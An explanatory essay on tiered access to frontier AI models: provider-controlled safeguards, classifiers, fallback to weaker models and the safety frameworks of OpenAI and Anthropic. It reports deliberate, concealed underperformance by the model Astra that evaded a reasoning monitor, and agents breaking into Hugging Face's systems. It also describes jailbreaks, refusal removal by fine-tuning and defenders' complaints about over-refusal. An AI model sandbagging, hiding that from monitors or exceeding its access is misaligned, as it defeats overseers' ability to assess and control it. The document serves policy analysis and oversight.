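# Tiered access to AI capabilities and the accountability of the providers that control it

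## What a provider controls when it serves a model

Tiered access gives different users different permissions for the same family of AI models. The provider, a company that develops a model and runs it for others on computers it controls, sorts its customers into classes. Each class has an access tier, a set of permissions that determines which models its members may use and which safeguards apply to them. Safeguards are measures that limit what a served model will do. Ordinary customers are in the default tier, which needs no special approval. A security firm or a biology laboratory may get a tier with fewer limits once the provider has verified the customer's identity.

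Providers justify tiers mainly on the grounds that much of what the strongest models can do is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The usual example is code that exploits a software flaw, which a security team writes to prove that the flaw needs fixing and a criminal writes to break in. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defended its restrictions this way in June 2026, arguing that the questions that help security professionals and biologists could be dangerous in other hands.

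### Serving a model and releasing its files

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with some code to run it. A developer that keeps the weights private and only serves the model can refuse a user or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download, run, alter or share it, and the developer can't control what they do with it.

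*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why this difference matters so much for software. Weights are both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A developer who shares the information cannot share only the harmless part of it. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a working chatbot. Shevlane adds that the developer cannot take shared information back and that the people who receive it can pass it on.

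In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case. Meta chose the recipients, but each of them held a copy, and the weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*).

A local copy also lets the user undo safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and further training on a small set of new examples (fine-tuning) can remove the refusals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. The user of a served model has no file to retrain. Shevlane compares served access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The provider also keeps control after granting access, just as the building's owner can cancel the card, change which doors it opens and see when its holder came in.

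Serving a model leaves some gaps in the provider's control. A customer can collect the model's answers in bulk and train a rival model on them, which the industry calls distillation. Thieves can steal the weights. A user can also try to persuade the model to do things it is meant to refuse, and most of the mechanisms described below exist to deal with such attempts.

### The path of one request

Suppose a systems administrator pastes server code into a chat window and asks for a program showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw in it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, describes the steps such a request goes through. Anthropic's process is similar, with one large difference at the second step.

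**The account.** Each request comes from an account, so the provider knows the account's tier and what the same user has asked before. The provider has already decided who may hold an account, what tier it belongs to and how many requests it may send. Some accounts belong to companies that build products on the model, which thousands of people use. OpenAI lets those companies label each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the product.

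**The input check.** A classifier is a smaller automated system that reads requests and answers and flags those in a restricted category, much as a spam filter flags email. OpenAI's first classifier only detects whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. The administrator's request does, so the conversation goes to a slower system, the "safety reasoner", which compares the model's answer with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

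The provider chooses the classifier's categories and how readily it flags requests. A more sensitive setting catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests flagged by mistake. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model cautiously. It reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but this figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it isn't an error rate.

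The provider also decides what happens after a flag. OpenAI blocks the answer and, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, lets the user retry on a less capable model. Anthropic automatically passes the request to a weaker model, an arrangement known as fallback.

**The model.** The next control is the set of refusals that the provider trained into the model months earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to help with debugging and with finding flaws in code when a human leads the work. OpenAI prohibits advanced malware for indiscriminate use and long autonomous searches for flaws in other people's live systems. The administrator's request falls somewhere between these permitted and prohibited uses.

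Trained refusals alone are imperfect. In OpenAI's test of the most severe class of biology prompts, the largest model in the family gave a safe response 94.3% of the time. Some users also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, much as a caller might pose as a guest's husband to get a room number from a hotel receptionist.

OpenAI runs classifiers on the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models as they write. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each word. If their pattern suggests harmful content, OpenAI stops displaying new text while a separate check examines the answer, then either resumes the answer or ends it.

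OpenAI's full monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in tests that the company deliberately made hard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the safeguards using information about their inner workings that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. In every round it found jailbreaks that worked across many forbidden cybersecurity requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was shown, and the institute expects further testing to find more. The safeguards make misuse slower and harder but don't rule it out, so someone has to judge when they are good enough for release. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group made a recommendation and the company decided.

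A provider can log requests, which helps it detect attacks that are visible only across many requests that each look innocent. For this reason, Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, block requests more strictly, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. OpenAI writes that the thresholds vary by product and will keep changing.

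### Model, willingness and checks

A tier can differ from the default in three ways: the underlying model, its trained willingness to help, and the checks around it. Two pairs of product names from 2026 show why it helps to distinguish them.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 calls them "two configurations", and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the same of the November 2026 version. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic can set these safeguards separately for each field. When it launched version 5, it planned a programme for biologists that removed the biology safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones.

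These checks can greatly limit what a customer can do with a model. In Anthropic's tests of offensive cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 made no progress with the classifiers set to block, although Anthropic describes the same model without them as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those tests. When a request triggers a classifier, the customer gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

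GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are a different kind of pair. Sol is the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training Sol further, partly so that it would refuse less. The background, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported, was that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that separate willingness from checks rather neatly. OpenAI put together a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login, and counted how often each configuration complied:

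| Configuration | Who gets it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal checks | Default tier | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cybersecurity checks | Approved defenders ("Daybreak Blue") | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users doing advanced security research and testing ("Daybreak Red") | 95.0% |

Removing the outer checks gained half a percentage point, while retraining gained 93 points. The outer checks had little effect on these requests because Sol itself was refusing them.

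OpenAI built this test from the most sensitive requests, and it says that its checks do block more ordinary, legitimate defensive work. The retrained model also differs from Sol in more than its refusals. It did better than Sol on one test of turning known flaws into working exploits but worse on a harder one, which left more of the target's defences switched on. The gap on the harder test narrowed when OpenAI let both models work for longer. The retrained model also scored lower than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI believes is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

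In practice, "approved" can mean quite different things for the administrator. Approval that only removes checks leaves every trained refusal in place. The refusals also look much alike to users. In sample answers that OpenAI published, Sol used almost the same words with the checks on and off to refuse a request to get around the password store on Apple computers.

### From staged release to tiers by identity

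In 2019, OpenAI made an early attempt to release a language model in stages. It trained GPT-2 in several sizes and at first published only the smaller ones, believing they would write less convincing fake news. Shevlane does not count this as structured access, his term for controlled, arm's-length use of a model, because the small versions were worse at everything and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. OpenAI came closer with GPT-3 in 2020, when it kept the weights, approved users individually and classified their purposes as permitted, forbidden or to be decided case by case. Shevlane's 2022 paper generalised from that arrangement and mentioned tiers for different types of user only in passing.

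Three years later, the industry's own classification included tiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguished limits on what a model knows, training in how it behaves, detection of misuse, control of access, and help for outside defenders. Under access control it listed user verification, tiers, staged deployment, and restrictions on what the model itself can access. Much of this was still only a possibility. For example, a developer "might" give verified medical researchers a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens.

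In 2026 providers moved from one set of rules for all paying customers towards rules that depend on who the customer is. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure companies in April. In May OpenAI began a limited preview of a specialised cybersecurity model alongside its existing access scheme for security teams, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak tiers followed in August. In October Anthropic replaced the single level of its verification programme for security work with three levels. Price does not separate these tiers, since Fable and Mythos cost the same per word.

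### What is left to the provider

Shevlane acknowledges the objection that this control gives power to companies with something to sell and little accountability for whom they turn away. One of his replies is that publishing the weights would not distribute that power either, because people who download a model gain the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection, since customers of a served model have neither the freedom nor the say. His better reply, which he offered in 2022 as a possibility, is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to minors.

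Where no such rule exists, the provider has discretion, meaning that it can decide a case as it sees fit because no rule settles the case and no body can overturn the decision. A nightclub doorman has discretion in this sense if he can turn people away for their looks, with no posted dress code and no manager to hear complaints. Under the terms of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Requiring a violation limits that discretion somewhat, but Anthropic both writes the policies and judges whether someone has broken them.

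The administrator's request depends on six decisions the provider makes. The provider decides what to restrict, usually using a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. It decides how to enforce the restriction and whether to tell the administrator about it. It also decides whom to exempt and on what proof, what to record and for how long, and when to withdraw access from someone who already has it.

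## Deciding which capabilities to restrict

Before customers use a model, the provider decides which of its abilities are dangerous enough to restrict. The large developers publish their procedure as a safety framework, in which they commit to testing their models for certain dangers and adding safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Some laws now require such a framework, but the companies still write most of the contents.

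### From threat model to release

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first chooses which dangers to look for. It closely tracks a capability if it can measure it and if someone could plausibly use it to cause severe harm that was out of reach with the tools of about 2021 and would be immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, staff write a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how the AI would help them.

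Choosing these areas involves a lot of judgement. In 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list because it said persuasion didn't meet the criteria, and moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research. A year later it wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. The list in that document includes harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, and the bar for harm is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI therefore assesses its models against two definitions of serious harm whose financial thresholds differ by a factor of hundreds.

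OpenAI then tests a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The automated tests have pass marks fixed in advance, called indicative thresholds, and human experts or outside laboratories may check the results with slower studies. OpenAI treats any score as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better tools or prompts might produce a higher one.

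The pass marks inform the verdict but don't settle it. OpenAI writes that its determination also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The capability thresholds themselves are mostly in words. There are two for each area:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human |
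| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

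OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model with a High rating, and a Critical rating extends that duty to development. To judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, staff list the ways harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. One argument OpenAI allows itself is "trust-based access", the claim that the people who get a capability won't use it for severe harm. It can support that claim with identity checks and policies that reserve stronger capabilities for trusted users.

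OpenAI gives no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also called the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and pointed out that a model might hugely strengthen human hackers well before it automated their work. It considered misuse of served models a fairly low-stakes problem, since small-scale misuse would probably come to light first and the developer could then withdraw the model.

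### Who decides and who can overrule them

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, may do so without the group's participation, and appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but nobody outside the company has the power to reverse them.

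Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Much of the current policy relies on Risk Reports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI explains that these reports assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is what a model adds to existing danger, and give the company's reasons for going ahead. If a decision depends partly on marginal risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Anthropic set up the Trust to choose some of the company's directors, and the Trust's members have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's change log, since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve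 the choice of reviewers. This is a somewhat more independent check than OpenAI's, although the Trust is still part of Anthropic's structure.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows the same general pattern, with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) observes that all three frameworks cover what a developer must do as capability rises but barely address who may then use the capability. This is mostly fair, since a High rating requires OpenAI to add safeguards but leaves OpenAI to decide which customers get an exemption.

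### GPT-5.3-Codex: restricted because the risk could not be ruled out

In February 2026 OpenAI rated a model High for cybersecurity for the first time. It gave the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as a precaution. According to its governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence that it has occurred".

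If a model fails a test of basic hacking skills, OpenAI can conclude that it is below the threshold, but a pass doesn't show that it is above, because exam-style tasks are easier than real attacks. As models improve and pass more of the tests, the company can no longer rule out that they have reached the threshold, so it restricts them by default. This caution is reasonable, but ordinary users lose some legitimate help because of an ability that nobody has demonstrated.

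### Mythos Preview and the November pause: held back until safeguards are ready

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it only to selected organisations. It later released the highly capable Fable 5 to everyone with the classifiers on, so high capability alone did not rule out general release. Anthropic probably treated the two models differently because by the time of Fable 5 it had safeguards it was willing to rely on.

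Anthropic has since resumed holding models back. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Fable 5.2 had come out earlier that month. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic itself judges when the filters are good enough to end it.

### GPT-6 Astra: rated Critical and released

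OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is the best documented of the three. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in the unreleased model. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

For a Critical model, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The document contained no such standard. Its sample safeguards were for High models, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In August the company took the narrower step of pausing only the internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet new security controls.

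OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further delays. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and restarted a large run on 28 August.

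Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how the framework is read. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the missing safeguards by announcing the new controls, and that work meeting them could continue. On a stricter reading, it fell short because a possibly Critical model stayed in use before anyone had written down what a Critical standard required. The framework does not assign anyone outside OpenAI to decide between these readings.

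On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating and called its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra came out two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because in one task the model failed with the flaw it was given and used another that it remembered.
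- On newer flaws, disclosed after Astra's training data ended, it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about.
- In a laboratory, with experts supervising but forbidden to offer ideas, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. That build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.
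- Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts described success against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's result is evidence against success on the best-defended targets. Under this wording, a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have used the same evidence to make a respectable case for High. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, somewhat to its own disadvantage, so its discretion favoured caution in this case.

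OpenAI released Astra to ordinary customers with strict cybersecurity safeguards. It gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders in its Daybreak Blue tier. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a program demonstrating a flaw under the default safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

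One finding in the system card casts doubt on the testing step for future models. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. This matters little for ratings based on high scores, as in cybersecurity, but more where a low score keeps a model below a threshold, as Astra's did for AI self-improvement and Critical biology. OpenAI reported only that Astra can hide underperformance when instructed to, not that it had underperformed on those tests.

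### Words or numbers

Vague thresholds could be replaced with numbers that bind the company, but the Astra evidence supports the objection that such numbers go out of date within months. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to assess High cybersecurity capability because models had become too good at them. Astra's first published result on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, was the maximum score. European regulators use the computing power used in training as a proxy for risk, but a fixed limit on it also becomes less meaningful over time because, as Toh and Jain point out, developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

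Test scores also depend on judgements that are not visible in the numbers. On one biology test with a pass mark of 80%, Astra scored 63%, partly because it refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating what the model knows. Counted that way, Astra scored 90%, so the rule for refusals determined whether it passed.

The reply is right about individual benchmarks, but it is a much weaker defence of the whole arrangement. A company can replace outdated tests and still commit, before each round of testing, to act on the new pass marks. Courts also have to judge what is "reasonable", and they don't leave that decision to the defendant, so the need for judgement doesn't explain why the company that profits from the release should be the judge.

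### Competitors' models and changes to the rules

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing them will not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's treatment of marginal risk raises the same issue.

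There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because a restriction mostly inconveniences defenders if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's last condition reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a company could loosen its restrictions considerably and still be slightly stricter than its worst competitor.

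Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. At OpenAI, changes go through the same process as releases, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months. Revisions don't always loosen a policy, and Anthropic used one of those updates to give the Trust its powers over outside review.

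On 18 August, between its first warning about Astra and the release, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite. In November, eleven weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI published its safeguards for research, internal use and public release as three separate stages. They include training without an internet connection and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Until the November publication, customers and outside critics had no comparable document against which to judge the September decision.

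### Should access narrow as capability rises?

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, propose as a general rule that the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the fewer people should have unconditional access to it. They describe three tiers. Systems for learning would be open to anyone, even anonymously. Systems for research and development would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations, with full logging.

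Four ratings determine a system's tier: capability ($C$), autonomy ($A$), the consequences of failure in its field ($D$), and its declared use and demonstrated safety ($S$). Each rating points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one wins:

$$T = \max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)$$

A research tool with modest abilities would therefore go into Tier 3 if it could act for long periods without supervision. Within these tiers, a ceiling $B(C, A, D, S)$ limits how widely the provider may offer the system. The ceiling never rises when any of the first three ratings increases, and never falls when demonstrated safety increases. It reaches zero at a maximum capability, above which nobody should build a system. Toh and Jain's curves are illustrations and are not based on measurements.

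Astra can work for more than a day on a broad goal and direct dozens of helper agents, which puts it near the top of the proposal's autonomy scale and so in Tier 3, where only vetted organisations could use it. Yet the version OpenAI gave the public completed very few requests to write exploits, and most people want it for other things. Because a system's highest rating determines its tier, a good safety record can widen access within Tier 3 but can't move a system out of it. The rule would therefore deny Astra to someone drafting a contract because a criminal might use it to write exploits. Restricting the dangerous functions, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, achieves much of the same protection while blocking fewer legitimate uses, provided the safeguards hold. The proposal would make more sense if it rated each function, or each combination of a model and its safeguards, separately.

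The formula also has no term for benefits. Security teams need strong models for the same reason attackers want them, and a ceiling based only on risk does not account for what defenders lose. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and they rely on broad access to the middle tier to reduce that effect.

The evidence cited for the rule supports a narrower conclusion. In that work, researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model for under $200. This is a good reason not to publish the weights of a dangerous model, but it has little bearing on how many customers should have access to a model that stays on the provider's computers.

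The more valuable part of Toh and Jain's proposal is that national AI safety institutes or an international standards body would assign the tiers, using published criteria and auditing the developer's claims. To separate the middle and top tiers, they would rely on dangerous-capability tests consistent with the developers' existing thresholds, so some of the vague wording would remain, but someone other than the seller would interpret it.

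## Blocking requests or sending them to a weaker model

After a provider decides which abilities to restrict, it has to recognise the requests that would use them. It must do this automatically, within moments, and usually without knowing who is asking or why. It will make mistakes, but it can choose whether to err more often by restricting requests it should allow or by allowing requests it should restrict.

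### From written rules to a cut-off

Anthropic begins with a document it calls a constitution, a set of rules about what the classifier should flag and what it should let through. In July 2026 Anthropic published the cybersecurity rules for Fable 5, which sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in the default tier |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
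| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but still block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

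Anthropic prohibits skills that help attackers much more than defenders. High-risk dual use is harder to handle because it covers the daily work of many security professionals. Anthropic writes that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can assess only the text, so Anthropic blocks the whole category for ordinary customers. This includes legitimate requests, such as a systems administrator asking for a program that exploits a flaw in the company's own server.

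The provider then has to turn the rules into training examples. For the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added versions of them that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and kept adding attacks generated by its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because these make widespread abuse possible. Training also needs harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, because a classifier trained without them would tend to flag anything that mentions malware.

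A trained classifier scores each conversation on how closely it resembles restricted material, and the provider acts on those that score above a cut-off it has chosen. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity system does this in two stages. A probe checks the model's activations on all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, which takes more compute than the probe, then examines only the flagged traffic, and the system combines the two results.

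The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They can therefore block a customer's request because of text someone else wrote.

Anthropic deliberately sets the cut-off so that it also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin and says that Fable 5's was much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also makes weak jailbreaks less useful, because a prompt that gets only slightly past the cut-off reaches something in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic considered the bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June to be one of these weak jailbreaks.

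Moving the cut-off only trades one kind of error for the other, while clearer rules and better training data can reduce both kinds of error. A provider can also reduce blocks by permitting something it used to forbid. A provider that announces "fewer blocks" may have done any of these, and they affect safety in quite different ways.

### What the customer gets instead

Anthropic usually answers a flagged request with a weaker model. Which one depends on the category and on the model the customer chose. The table combines the current rules for the Fable models with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

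| Category | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Does the customer pay for a block before any output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Yes |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No such classifier | Yes |
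| Distillation | Outright block | Outright block | Outright block | Yes |

The frontier model category is narrow, covering tasks such as building the infrastructure for training across many machines or designing AI chips. Anthropic at first hid the restrictions on these tasks from users. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The distillation classifiers flag attempts to make a model write out its internal reasoning, but users can still ask the model why it did something. At launch in June, Anthropic sent flagged distillation requests to Opus 4.8 too, and only later began blocking them outright.

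Anthropic's own apps switch to the weaker model automatically and notify the user, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the same classifier again. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation so they can edit the message.

Companies that build products on the model have to request fallback themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that they must do this on every call, and that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and leave the setting out. Without it, the product receives a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the product also receives a refusal if the weaker model is overloaded. The same harmless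 question can therefore get a slightly worse answer in one product and no answer in another.

At launch, Bricken and colleagues told developers that they wouldn't be charged for a request blocked before any output. Anthropic now charges for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". This is presumably because attackers could otherwise try thousands of variations on a prompt for free. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories, but it doesn't publish the rates.

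The charges are small for most people. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of new material costs $1. If a classifier interrupts an answer partway, the customer pays for the input and for the text produced so far, whatever the category. The customer also pays for the weaker model's answer at that model's own rate, with a credit towards the cost of having a second model process the conversation. Still, a biologist with a legitimate request now has to pay, as well as face the inconvenience, when Anthropic blocks it by mistake.

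OpenAI often makes the customer wait instead. Its larger GPT-5.6 models have a slower check, which OpenAI calls an additional safety check. If an answer fails it, the user sees the message "This content can't be shown". Where OpenAI offers a retry, the user can choose to try again with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model to which the additional checks don't apply.

A delay seems a milder penalty than a weaker answer, but OpenAI can apply it much more widely. An account that sends many risky-looking requests may face the additional check on everything it sends to the larger models, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. The checks can carry over between ChatGPT and Codex. They are temporary but have no fixed length, and new flags extend them. If a security analyst's ordinary work keeps triggering the classifier, these false positives could slow the analyst's service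 for everything, even drafting an email.

Customers can report a mistake with the thumbs-down button, but doing so doesn't lift the checks. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks someone's legitimate requests, it asks them to contact support with the exact message, the time and a description of the task. It also suggests rewording requests to focus on a defensive purpose and leaving out unnecessary exploit details, but warns that rewording doesn't change what it allows.

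### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose a request has probability $p$ of being harmful. Let $H$ be the harm from allowing a harmful request and $B$ the loss from blocking a harmless one. Allowing the request costs $pH$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)B$. The provider should block when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{B}{H+B}.$$

If the harm is 1,000 times the loss, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The provider should then block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. A wide safety margin can therefore be sensible. Anthropic made essentially this argument about biology, where it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

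Verifying users changes the result by lowering $p$. Imagine a request worded in a way that is 100 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If 200 in every million requests from the general public are harmful, this one has about a 2% chance of being harmful. If only one in a million requests from verified security firms is harmful, the same words from such a firm have about a 0.01% chance. With the 0.1% break-even point, the provider should block the stranger and answer the firm. (All these numbers are invented.)

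Evidence other than formal verification also changes $p$. Anthropic says it is refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by considering "account trust signals", which can lower $p$, while OpenAI's account-wide checks use recent behaviour to raise it. None of this lowers $H$, because a criminal who steals a verified account can do at least as much damage as before. The estimate of $p$ for verified users therefore has to include the chance of theft or deception.

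Fallback changes the other two quantities. A harmless customer loses only the difference between the two models' answers, so $B$ is smaller and the provider can reasonably flag more requests. But fallback prevents only the extra harm the stronger model would have added, so it makes sense only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer. In its tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so attackers and defenders who set off the classifiers both get roughly the capability of Opus 4.8.

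The formula doesn't specify who sets the values of $H$ and $B$, and the two companies' published rules don't include any. Outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a cyberattack or a weapon, and customers bear most of the loss from false positives. The provider bears part of both through its reputation and sales. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, as saying that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. This kind of pressure probably works well for programmers, who are numerous and can switch providers, but less well for toxicologists.

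### An invented example

When harmful requests are rare, the trade-off is steeper than most people expect. As a made-up example, suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, and can choose between two classifier settings.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0.5% | 3% |
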